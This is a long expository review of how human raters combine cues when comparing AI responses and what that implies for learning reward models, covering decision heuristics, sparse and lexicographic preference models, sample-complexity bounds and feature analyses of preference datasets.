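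Bergert and Nosofsky (2007) had earlier found the opposite. Their participants learned from feedback which of two pictured insects was more poisonous. Most came to rely on a single feature, and their response times fitted a model in which people check features one at a time. Atun and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Take-the-best and weighting never predicted different choices on the training pairs, so participants had no chance to learn that one feature was not enough. They also had to find the features in a picture, and each feature was either present or absent. Like these participants, raters of AI text have to find the cues themselves.

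### Thresholds and ignored features in kidney allocation

People also simplify the cues themselves. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, number of dependents and time on the waiting list. Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some, for example, cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Several ignored a feature they considered relevant when the patients differed little on it.

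In hard cases, eight people gave a single feature as their reason, while four awarded points to each patient and compared the totals. But one participant thought that the positives and negatives canceled out and then chose the patient who had waited longest, so it is hard to say whether that person used one cue or all of them. Another gave waiting time more weight in one comparison than in the previous one because the patients were closer on everything else, so this person's weights in one comparison would not have applied to the next.

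Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a statistical model around such descriptions. In the first stage, a separate function h for each feature converts its value into a contribution to the patient's score. In the second stage, the model adds up the contributions and compares the patients:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ)] ).

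Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If every h is a straight line, the result is ordinary logistic regression, in which a second dependent adds as much as the first. In the two-stage model, h can also rise and then level off, which represents a threshold, or stay flat, which represents an ignored feature. The shape of each h can also depend on the value of one other feature. Because the model gives each patient a single score, it cannot represent circular preferences like those of the laptop shopper in the previous section.

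Cousins and colleagues fitted the model to 55 people from two earlier studies, each of whom had judged several hundred pairs of patients over ten days. They fitted it separately for each person, training on 70 percent of the choices and testing on the rest. The two-stage model predicted 90 percent of the choices correctly in both studies. Plain logistic regression predicted 90 percent in the first and 89 percent in the second.

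The two models nevertheless represented the same people's judgments differently. For one participant, dependents and alcohol consumption mattered most in both models, and past crimes hardly mattered. In the two-stage model, but not in logistic regression, the first dependent also counted for much more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model was 78 percent accurate for this person, and logistic regression was 76 percent accurate. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data, so it is weak evidence for the extra detail, which may still be right.

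The researchers also tested the models on five simulated deciders whose rules they knew. One preferred a patient with any dependents to one with none, and used years of life gained, then waiting time, only to break ties. Although the rules were generally not weighted sums of the raw features, logistic regression averaged 85 percent, compared with 89 percent for the two-stage model. The two-stage model also recovered the thresholds built into one decider, which gives some reason to trust the curves it learns. The researchers could not check those curves the same way for the real participants, because their true rules are unknown.

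A good predictive fit is therefore poor evidence about how someone decides. Two models that fit the test cases equally well can disagree about other cases. Nearly every feature in the kidney studies took only three values, such as zero, one or two dependents. Between a patient with six dependents and a patient with one, the straight-line model would give the first a large advantage and a threshold model would give none. Similarly, a reward model's high accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses does not show that it would agree with raters about a response with six times the usual number of headings.

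### Why crude linear models predict so well

Psychologists knew long before reward models that a weighted sum can predict well without being the right account. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed evidence on improper linear models, which are weighted sums whose weights nobody has optimized. In one study, graduate students predicted the grades of 90 other students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Linear models fitted to those predictions reached 0.50, and models with random weights of the correct sign averaged 0.51. Equal weights reached 0.60, compared with 0.57 for regression weights tested on new data.

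Random weights did as well as weights taken from the judges. A linear model can predict well once it has the right cues and the right sign for each, so good predictions do not show that its weights match the judge's, let alone that the judge used the same method.

The reason is that changing the weights often changes the totals very little. Dawes gives the example of two weighted sums, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which put opposite priorities on the same two cues. If X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two sums still have a correlation of 0.80. We can turn this into a rate of agreement. If the cues follow a normal distribution and two scores have a correlation of ρ, they favor the same option in a fraction

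1 − arccos(ρ)/π

of pairs. For ρ = 0.80, this is about 80 percent. The same formula applies to the number of cues. Someone who looks only at X and someone who weighs X and Y equally will agree on 75 percent of pairs if the cues are uncorrelated, and on 83 percent if the cues have a correlation of 0.5. Good qualities often go together in AI responses, because a stronger model tends to do better on several at once, and this makes the two kinds of rater harder to tell apart.

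In 1923 Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, suggested using linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind". By 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman was more cautious. He called such a model a "paramorphic representation" of the judge, meaning that a weighted sum can simulate the judgments even if the judge never computes one.

Dawes notes that linear models work well when more of each cue predicts a better outcome whatever the values of the other cues. Requests to a chatbot often break this condition, since added detail improves a tutorial but makes the answer to a yes-or-no question worse. A model with one fixed weight for detail should make systematic mistakes on a mix of the two, and those mistakes may be better evidence of how raters judge than its overall accuracy is.

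### Asking people how they decided

Asking people which cues they used may not settle the question either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They reviewed experiments in which something changed people's behavior but the people could not report it. In one, people who feared snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. It sped up at a slide that announced an electric shock but stayed steady at pictures of snakes. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than others who thought the sounds were just noise, yet they did not report being less afraid. In another, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and moved toward the view they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported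 their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgments with general theories about what causes what. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. A rater who prefers an answer because it is longer might therefore sincerely say that they chose it for its accuracy, which is a plausible reason.

Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the supporting studies used the wrong statistical tests. Much of the evidence also concerns changes in attitude or fear, which are very different from comparing two options on a list of attributes.

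More recent evidence is more favorable to self-report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or movies described by nine attributes. The participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights fitted to the choices. The average correlations were 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44. Excluding participants who had used a single attribute, and so had only to name it, lowered the average correlations only slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

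Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for guessing the participant's weights correctly, but their guesses were less accurate than the participant's own. This suggests that participants knew something about their decisions that the choices did not reveal.

Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47 percent correctly identified their whole method, such as relying on one attribute or weighting several equally, although guessing would have given about 17 percent. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews had similar difficulty. Many said that weighing the features best described what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Some also confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

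The study by Morris and colleagues does not fully avoid the identification problem, because it checks self-reports against a model fitted to choices. The list of possible methods did not include switching at random between single attributes. Someone who decided that way could appear to be weighing several attributes, and their accurate report of using one at a time would count as a mistake. The attributes were also laid out in a table, where all of them were easy to notice. By Nisbett and Wilson's own account, self-reports should be most accurate under those conditions. Raters of AI text may be much less aware of cues such as rhythm, or which response appeared first.

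### Data that would separate the accounts

Developers could learn a good deal about how many cues raters use from labels alone if they designed the pairs to test this. Suppose again that a rater cares about correctness, directness and formatting in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and that answer A leads on correctness and formatting but trails on directness. If all three gaps widen by the same factor, a rater who looks at one randomly drawn cue still chooses A two-thirds of the time, because the size of the gaps makes no difference once they are large enough to notice. A rater who weighs the cues together chooses A more reliably as the gaps widen, because the total difference grows. A rater who strictly follows take-the-best chooses A every time, even when the gaps are small.

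Designed pairs can also reveal thresholds. If raters compare versions of an answer with zero, one, two and four factual errors, their choices will show whether later errors matter as much as the first. To test for trade-offs, a researcher can keep one error in an answer and add small advantages until raters begin to prefer it. In practice, cues in text are hard to change separately. Correcting an error may lengthen the answer, and making an answer more direct may remove details that some raters wanted.

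Response times would help distinguish raters who still look alike, but they are harder to interpret for text than for a table of numbers. The participants in Paris decided in about a second and a half, whereas a rater may spend minutes reading, and longer responses take longer to read whatever the rater's strategy. Researchers would have to start timing after the rater finishes reading, or use short responses of equal length. They would also need many judgments from each person. With 150 choices, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.08, so an effect as small as the simulated −0.18 would barely stand out for one rater. With 20, chance moves it by more than 0.2, which would hide the effect.

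Records of what raters look at would supplement their choices, though they are better at ruling cues out than at counting the ones a rater used. A rater who never opened a cited source cannot have checked a quotation against it during the task, but one who did may still have chosen the response for its better headings. Collecting these records by hiding parts of a response behind boxes, as Mouselab does, may itself push people toward simpler strategies. Eye tracking avoids this problem, as do logs of whether a rater scrolled to the end, opened a cited source or ran the code.

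## How many comparisons are needed when few features matter

If only a few features matter to raters, their preferences could be learned from fewer comparisons, whether or not their choices reveal how they use those features. A reward model with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 weights to estimate. If nearly all the true weights are zero, a method that exploits this needs far fewer comparisons. The reduction depends on whether raters rely on the same features every time.

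### A reward with few nonzero weights

Yao and colleagues describe each response by a list of d numbers, its features, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one, with the difference in reward divided by a number that represents how random the choices are. The sparse version adds the assumption that at most k of the d weights are nonzero. The learner doesn't know which ones and may not know k either.

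Yao and colleagues measure error by squaring the gap between the estimated and true reward differences for each compared pair, then averaging over all n pairs. Earlier work had shown that when every weight may be nonzero, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n, so a developer who doubles the number of features, d, must also double the number of comparisons to keep the same accuracy. Yao and colleagues proved that when only k weights are nonzero, the lowest guaranteed error is proportional to (k/n) log(d/k).

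For a fixed error, the number of comparisons therefore grows with d in the general case and with k log(d/k) in the sparse case. With 2,048 features, of which 20 matter, the two quantities are 2,048 and about 93, a 22-fold difference. The saving shrinks as more features matter:

| Features that matter, out of 2,048 | k log(d/k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 93 |
| 60 | 212 |
| 200 | 465 |

For raters who settle each comparison on one of sixty cues, the row for 60 applies, not the first row.

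These figures leave out constants, so a developer can't use them to decide how many comparisons to collect. The constants in the proofs are large. For example, when rewards differ by at most 1, the constant in the best method's guarantee is about 1,300. With 20 relevant features, a developer relying on that guarantee would need more than 12 million comparisons to be 95 percent sure that the estimated reward differences are typically within 0.1 of the true ones. Constants like these usually greatly overstate the number of comparisons needed, so the theory is a better guide to how that number grows than to the number itself.

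### The price of not knowing which features matter

A developer who knew the 20 relevant features in advance could delete the rest and would need a number of comparisons proportional to 20. The extra factor of log(2,048/20), or about 4.6, comes from having to find those 20 features among the 2,048.

There are about 6 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 features from 2,048. Each label answers a yes-or-no question, so at best it rules out half of the remaining sets. Even if raters never made mistakes, being sure of the right set would take at least 159 labels. For k features chosen from d, the logarithm of the number of sets is roughly k log(d/k) + k, which is why the same expression appears in the error rate.

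Irrelevant features therefore add little to the number of comparisons needed. If the list of features doubles to 4,096 while the same 20 matter, k log(d/k) rises only from 93 to 106. If the number of relevant features doubles instead, it rises to 157.

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a similar count to work out how many differently trained language models a developer would need to serve users who each care about only S of d qualities. The result includes the factor (ed/S)^S, an upper limit on the number of ways to choose the qualities. The paper gives two reasons why a few models might be enough. Users may give most of their weight to a few qualities, or the reward models for different qualities may be so highly correlated that a few can stand in for the rest. In one experiment, a set of models built for four well-chosen qualities had good guarantees for all 19. The paper attributes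 this mainly to the correlations, so the result is not evidence that users ignored the other 15 qualities.

### What the penalty does

The method that achieves the best rate fits a separate model to every possible set of k features and keeps the best one. No computer could do this for 6 × 10⁴⁷ sets. Yao and colleagues therefore also studied a practical method, which minimizes

(average penalty for mispredicted choices) + β(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + … + |θ_d|).

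The second part is the l1 penalty, which adds β for each unit of weight on any feature. A feature's weight is therefore nonzero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. All other weights go to exactly zero. A penalty on squared weights would shrink them all but seldom make any exactly zero, because reducing a weight that is already near zero lowers that penalty by almost nothing.

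The right β depends on the amount of data. In n comparisons, an irrelevant feature will appear by chance to predict the labels slightly, and the typical size of this false signal is proportional to 1/√n. The penalty has to exceed the largest false signal among all d features, so in theory β should be proportional to √(log(2d)/n). With four times as many comparisons, the penalty should be half as large. In simulations with 100 features, the best values of β followed this pattern closely.

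How well the method works also depends on how the features vary together. In general, Yao and colleagues could guarantee only that the error shrinks with √(k log d / n), so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. If the data meet a restricted eigenvalue condition, the error shrinks with (k log d)/n, and twice as many comparisons are enough. For 20 relevant features out of 2,048, k log d is about 152, compared with 93 for the method that tries every set.

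The condition rules out features that are too hard to tell apart. Suppose that in every pair, the response with more headings also has more bullet points, by exactly the same amount. A model that rewards only headings then makes the same predictions as one that rewards only bullet points, and collecting more such pairs can't show which is right. When there are more features than comparisons, some changes to the weights always leave every prediction the same. The condition is called "restricted" because it requires only that changes concentrated on a few features noticeably alter the predicted differences. When it holds, the theory guarantees that the estimated weights are close to the true ones. Otherwise, the model may have put its weight on the wrong features, even if its predictions are good.

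Real preference data may well fail the condition, because length, detail and formatting tend to rise together. The condition also requires every feature to vary noticeably between responses, so the total difference between two responses has to grow with the number of features, d. But the theory treats the limit on that difference as a fixed constant. The constants behind the faster rate therefore can't all stay the same as d grows, unless the weights shrink.

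### Tests on real preference data

Yao and colleagues tested the l1 penalty on reward models built from small language models. They used rm-static, a dataset of 76,300 comparisons between machine-written responses, and SHP, a preference dataset with responses written by people. They replaced each language model's last layer with one that outputs a score, and applied the penalty only to the new layer.

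Adding the penalty when training the whole network on rm-static raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 0.9 percentage points, both for a model with 70 million parameters and for one with a billion. In a fuller set of results, which adds a three-billion-parameter model and the second dataset, the gains ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Those figures use whichever of 13 penalty strengths gave the highest average accuracy. The baseline had no such setting to choose, so part of the gain may be luck. Model size had a larger effect than the penalty. Going from 70 million parameters to a billion raised the baseline's accuracy on rm-static from 60.5 to 66.8 percent. These results also don't test the theory directly, because it assumes fixed features and training the whole network changes them.

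In a second experiment, the researchers trained only the last layer of the billion-parameter model, which has 2,048 inputs, and froze the rest. They set the l1 penalty in advance at 0.5/√n. Accuracy improved by at least 3 percent for every sample size they tried. This setup is closer to the one in the theory, but the gain doesn't show that only a few weights are truly nonzero. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, a model without a penalty can fit almost any set of labels, including the raters' mistakes, so any method that keeps the weights small might help. A better test of sparsity would compare the l1 penalty with an equally well-tuned penalty on squared weights, which keeps all the features.

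With 800 comparisons from rm-static, the penalized model kept about 4.5 percent of its 2,048 coordinates, or about 92. That rose to about 7.5 percent, or about 154, with 3,200 comparisons. The percentages for the other dataset were almost the same, at 4.2 and 7.2. Yao and colleagues conclude that the penalty selects a small and informative set of features.

The coordinates are activations of a neural network, which need not correspond to anything a rater would notice, so these numbers should not be read as counts of human cues. If raters care only about length, and the network represents length as the sum of a hundred activations, the fitted model needs a hundred nonzero weights for a single cue. A single activation could also mix length, headings and politeness. Sparse autoencoders, such as the one Movva and colleagues used to describe preference data, are designed to produce features that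 people can name, but the activations in this experiment had not passed through one.

The number of features kept also depends on the penalty, which the researchers halved as the sample grew from 800 to 3,200. A smaller penalty lets in weaker features, so the number kept would probably rise whether 50 coordinates mattered or all 2,048 did. If only a few coordinates mattered, the number should eventually level off, but two sample sizes can't show whether it does.

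### When each pair is judged on different features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, start from the opposite assumption. In their model every feature can have a nonzero weight, but a person comparing two items uses only those features that stand out in that pair. The difference in score in the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

D = Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), summed only over the features that stand out between A and B.

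In the simplest version, the features that stand out are the t features on which the two items differ most. If t equals the total number of features, the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If t is 1, each judgment uses a single feature, as in take-the-best. But take-the-best uses the most valid cue that differs at all between the items, whereas this model uses the feature with the largest difference, even if that feature has little weight.

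When people use all d features in every comparison, on the order of d log d comparisons are enough to learn the weights to a fixed accuracy, provided the features vary enough and no choice is close to certain. When people use only one feature in each comparison, and use every feature equally often, Bower and Balzano's bound rises to the order of d² log d. With 100 features, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 comparisons in the first case and 46,000 in the second.

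The difference arises because a comparison that uses every feature gives some information about every weight, while one that uses a single feature gives information only about that feature's weight. If each comparison uses just one of a hundred features, each weight has to be learned from a hundredth of the data. This kind of sparsity therefore makes the weights harder to learn and increases the number of labels needed.

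Both figures are sufficient numbers of comparisons, and Bower and Balzano did not prove that fewer would fail. They also measure error differently from Yao and colleagues, using the distance between the estimated and true weights over all features together instead of the error in predicted differences. Predicting one more single-feature comparison requires only the relevant weight to be right, and a rough calculation suggests that order d comparisons would be enough. The larger number is for learning all the weights well enough to rank items on every feature at once. A developer who trains an AI system against a reward model needs something closer to the full set of accurate weights, since training can change features that seldom decided a comparison in the data.

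Features that rarely stand out require especially many comparisons. If a feature decides only one comparison in a thousand, the model learns almost nothing about its weight from the other 999. If it never decides one, the model cannot learn its weight from any amount of data. For example, raters may care a great deal about whether a quotation is genuine, but if the responses always differ more on something else, their labels will not show that they care.

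The whole analysis assumes the learner is told which features each person used in each comparison, but ordinary preference labels don't include this information. Developers could ask raters which features they used. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a related approach that collects feedback in natural language and limits the Bradley-Terry model to a few interpretable dimensions.

A wrong guess about the selection rule can make the estimated weights less accurate. Bower and Balzano simulated 100 items with ten features and generated choices that each used one feature. With more comparisons, a model with the correct rule estimated the weights better, but a standard model that used all ten features did not. When the simulated choices used three features each, models that assumed two or four did about equally well, and the model that assumed one did worst.

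### Circular choices and legislative districts

Judging each pair on its own most salient feature can lead to circular choices. Suppose raters score three answers from 0 to 10 on three equally important features:

| Answer | Correctness | Directness | Formatting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 5 | 16 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |

A and B differ most on correctness, so A tends to beat B. B and C differ most on directness, so B tends to beat C. But C and A differ most on formatting, so C tends to beat A, although A has the highest total. No fixed set of scores can reproduce this cycle. These raters have no thresholds, unlike the laptop shopper, who ignored small differences in price. The cycle arises only because the feature they use changes from pair to pair.

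Bower and Balzano looked for such effects in data on US legislative districts that Kaufman, King and Komisarchik had collected. Participants saw pictures of two districts and chose the more compact one, roughly the one with the less sprawling shape. In one set of three districts, everyone chose A over B, 67 percent chose B over C, and only 70 percent chose A over C. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow this, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must beat C by at least as wide a margin as it beats B. Bower and Balzano's explanation is that A differs from both others in how far its outline bends inward, while B and C look similar on that feature, so people comparing those two have to consider everything else.

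Of 48 such sets of three, 17 broke this rule, but none was circular. Chance may explain some of the 17, because with an average of 55 judgments per pair, random variation typically moves a share of 70 percent by about six points. Disagreement between participants could also contribute, since pooled choices can break the rule even if every individual obeys it.

The researchers then trained their model on 5,150 of these comparisons and checked its ranking of districts against rankings that people had made of many districts at once. They measured agreement on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. Their model did better than the standard model with all 27 features on six of the seven test sets. In the two sets with many participants (298 and 103), the improvement was small, from 0.09 to 0.14 and from 0.18 to 0.26. It was larger in most of the other five sets, rising from 0.06 to 0.42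 in one, but those five came from only four students. The training data also contained just 94 distinct pairs. These results modestly support the idea that people use different features for different pairs.

A second dataset, of judgments about which of two shoes was more open, pointed, sporty or comfortable, gave no such support. The two models predicted these judgments about equally well, never differing by more than two percentage points. As with the kidney choices in Cousins and colleagues' study, similar accuracy does not show how people decided.

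### Writing a lexicographic rule as a score

A lexicographic rule also uses few cues in most judgments. If the cues are yes-or-no, a weighted sum can represent the rule as long as each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Suppose correctness has a weight of 4, directness 2 and formatting 1. An answer that is only correct gets 4, and one that is direct and well formatted but wrong gets 3. Correctness therefore decides unless the answers tie on it, and then directness decides.

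Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, note that a lexicographic comparison of yes-or-no cues is the same as a comparison of two binary numbers. A binary number that starts with 1, such as 100, is larger than any number of the same length that starts with 0, such as 011. If each cue has twice the weight of the next, the most important of 20 cues has 524,288 times the weight of the least important.

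The model must also make the choices nearly certain. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters choose the correct answer over the direct and well-formatted one only 73 percent of the time, because the scores differ by 1. With weights of 20, 10 and 5, the figure is 99.3 percent. But the sizes of the weights are hard to estimate from nearly certain choices, since weights of 30, 14 and 6 would produce almost the same labels. The error bound in Bower and Balzano's theorem grows with e^b, where b is the largest difference in score. With weights of 20, 10 and 5, b is 35, which makes the bound useless, even though a researcher could learn the order of the cues from a handful of well-chosen pairs.

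Schmitt and Martignon proved that the number of ordinary comparisons needed to learn a lexicographic rule grows in proportion to the number of cues. The same is true of a weighted sum with a free weight for every cue. A lexicographic rule saves the rater effort because each judgment depends on only one cue, but the learner has to find every cue's place in the order. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* instead considers a learner that sees only the products people chose in the past, not those they rejected, and gives an upper bound on the number of examples needed that grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes.

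Finding the best order can also take an enormous amount of computation. If some order gets every comparison right, a simple procedure finds it by picking the cue that does best, setting aside the pairs that cue decides, and repeating with the rest. Take-the-best, which ranks the cues by their validity over all pairs, can miss that order. When no order is perfect, as with any realistic set of labels, Schmitt and Martignon proved that no efficient algorithm can always find the best one, or even one whose number of mistakes is within a fixed multiple of the minimum, unless P equals NP (which most computer scientists doubt). This result concerns the worst case, and with ten cues a computer can try all 3.6 million orders.

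### Attributes that vary continuously

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no score, including a weighted sum, can represent a lexicographic preference over two attributes that can each take any value in a range.

Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose such a score u exists, and write u(a, 1) and u(a, 2) for the scores of two options that have the value a on the first attribute and the values 1 and 2 on the second. The second option is better, so there is a gap between u(a, 1) and the higher score u(a, 2). For any larger value b, both u(b, 1) and u(b, 2) must lie above u(a, 2), because the first attribute takes priority. Every value of the first attribute therefore has its own gap, and none of the gaps overlap. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as real numbers. But all the fractions can be arranged in a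 numbered list and the real numbers cannot, so no such u exists.

This does not strictly apply to AI responses, because texts are strings of characters that can be put in a numbered list, and Dean also shows that a score always exists for options that can be listed. In practice, the problem is that the score needs extreme weights. Suppose a rater always puts accuracy before brevity, accuracy is measured in steps of 0.01, and brevity runs from 0 to 1. The weight on accuracy must then be more than 100 times the weight on brevity, or more than 1,000 times with steps of 0.001. A reward model that learns moderate weights will let a large gain in brevity outweigh a small loss of accuracy, which the rater would never accept.

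Even extreme weights cannot reproduce circular preferences like those of the laptop shopper, which come from thresholds.

### Learning several rewards and their order

One solution is to give up the single score. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, learn several rewards and the order in which they apply. For each reward, their model calculates the probability that option A is clearly better than option B:

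P(A clearly better on reward i) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − ε)).

Here ε is the difference needed before a reward counts, and α is how consistent the choices are. With two rewards, the probability of preferring A is the chance that A is clearly better on the first, plus the chance that neither is clearly better on the first multiplied by the chance that A is clearly better on the second. Earlier methods needed a list of attributes and learned only their order. This method learns the rewards themselves, along with the thresholds, by maximizing the probability of the observed choices.

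The researchers first tested the method on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts judged treatments first by whether they kept the patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level, and only then by how well they shrank the tumor. From 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, the method predicted 92.4 percent of new choices correctly, compared with 89.1 percent for a method that learned a single reward. The result varied by about 2.7 points across five runs. The test favored the method because the choices came from the same kind of model that it assumes. When the simulated experts used a single weighted reward instead, the two methods did equally well (96.9 and 97.0 percent), which suggests that allowing for a second reward reduces accuracy very little.

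In another simulation, an artificial decider with ten rewards, ordered by priority, generated 10,000 comparisons. Adding a second and then a third reward to the fitted model improved its predictions sharply. Further rewards helped less, and those after the seventh didn't help at all. The last three rewards mattered only when the options tied on everything above them, and their effect was smaller than the noise in the labels. Counting the rewards in the best-fitting short model would therefore have given seven priorities or fewer, when the decider had ten.

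Hüyük and colleagues also applied the method to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by liver transplants in the United States. Each transplant counted as a preference for the recipient over the other patients on the waiting list. The researchers described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many days of life the liver would add). A single reward implied a constant trade-off, in which about 1.6 extra days of benefit made up for one day less of need. The ordered model put need first, and no benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than 65 days.

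That order matches the allocation procedure, in which officials offer each liver first to the sickest patients, and clinicians may decline it and wait for one that would benefit their patient more. The lexicographic pattern may therefore come from the procedure, even if every clinician weighs need and benefit together.

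## How well a short list of features predicts the labels in preference datasets

Yao and colleagues' proof that reward learning can need less preference data assumes that most features have zero weight. One test of whether real preference data meet this assumption is how well a short list of features predicts the labels. The result depends a good deal on where the list comes from.

### Lists that researchers chose

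Early studies of AI feedback used features that the researchers picked in advance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most written by language models, and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the errors with a lasso regression, which uses the l1 penalty described in the previous section. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text had much smaller weights.

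This doesn't mean that raters use only six cues. The four error types with no weight each occurred in less than 1 percent of the texts, which made it almost impossible to detect whether people mind them. The small weight on factual errors is also hard to interpret, because a regression tends to underestimate the weight of a feature that people record unreliably. The crowdworkers agreed with each other less about factual errors than about any other type, and in a later experiment they reported fewer of them than the researchers did. The workers' overall impression of a text also affected what they marked. When a text answered a different request from the one shown, they reported more factual errors in it, although they were told to judge facts independently of the request.

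In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. GPT-4 judged each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more polite, more truthful or closer to the user's stated beliefs. A logistic regression on these judgments correctly predicted 71.3 percent of 1,000 held-out labels. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 percent.

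No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so this success did not come from two or three dominant features. Small effects add up. If a response leads on five features that would each raise its chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent, the regression predicts a 77 percent chance. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found similar results. Length, sentiment and politeness each had weak effects, and adding several named features to a reward model improved it far more than adding any one of them.

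Many of the 23 features are broad judgments, such as "better written", "more relevant" or "more informative". Deciding which of two responses is better written requires weighing many smaller cues. The regression may therefore predict well because GPT-4 had already weighed most of those cues when it judged the features.

### Principles recovered from the labels

In constitutional AI, developers give a language model written principles and have it judge responses by them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start from existing labels and look for the principles that best reproduce them.

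A language model reads one labeled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each principle to every pair and records which response the principle favors, or that it doesn't apply. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs, ranks the rest by the number of labels they predict correctly minus the number they predict incorrectly, and keeps the top few. To test these principles, the researchers put them in a language model's instructions and count how often its choices match the labels on new pairs.

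They tried this on AlpacaEval, a small set of human judgments, using 65 pairs to find the principles and 65 to test them. On the original labels, GPT-4o did no better with the principles than without them, because its judgments already matched most of the raters' preferences, so they reversed every label. GPT-4o then agreed with only 27 percent of the labels without the principles and 66 percent with them. A short list can evidently carry a lot of information about a set of labels. But high agreement with ordinary human labels is weak evidence that the list is informative, since the model applying it would match most of those labels without it.

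Findeis and colleagues also warn that several sets of principles may fit the same labels equally well, and that a set that fits may not contain the rules people actually followed.

### A list learned from the responses

Movva and colleagues wanted a list of features that didn't depend on anyone's guesses about what matters. They began with an embedding model, which turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its content. Subtracting one response's numbers from the other's describes how the two differ, but not in a form that a person can read.

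A sparse autoencoder then makes this description readable. Its encoder converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 feature values and sets all but the largest to zero, leaving an average of four per pair. Its decoder estimates the original numbers from the remaining values. Training adjusts both parts to make these estimates as accurate as possible, so the 32 features come to represent the most common ways in which responses differ. A positive value means that response A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that response B does. Training doesn't use the labels, so the features capture differences between responses whether or not they matter to raters.

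To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs for which the feature has large values and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second language model then reads 300 other pairs and decides which response in each pair fits the description better. The researchers keep the feature only if these decisions reliably match the feature's values. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed this check in each of the seven datasets.

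Only then do the labels come in. For each named feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function. The length term is there because longer responses win more often in many datasets. Without it, a feature such as "gives examples" could get credit for length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate. On Arena, for instance, a response that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often than one of the same length that didn't.

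Movva and colleagues compared the ten strongest features from their method with the ten strongest principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of their 50 features, 43 predicted the labels after controlling for length and the other features, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with specifics, and did not reflect that Arena users often preferred unsafe responses.

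### How much the list predicts

The researchers put all 32 features into one regression and calculated its AUC, the chance that it gives response A a higher probability of winning in a random pair where A won than in a random pair where A lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared the result with a regression on the full embeddings and a reward model they had fine-tuned from a three-billion-parameter language model.

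| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of reward model's gain over guessing | Named features that predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% | 7 of 22 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% | 13 of 23 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% | 29 of 31 |
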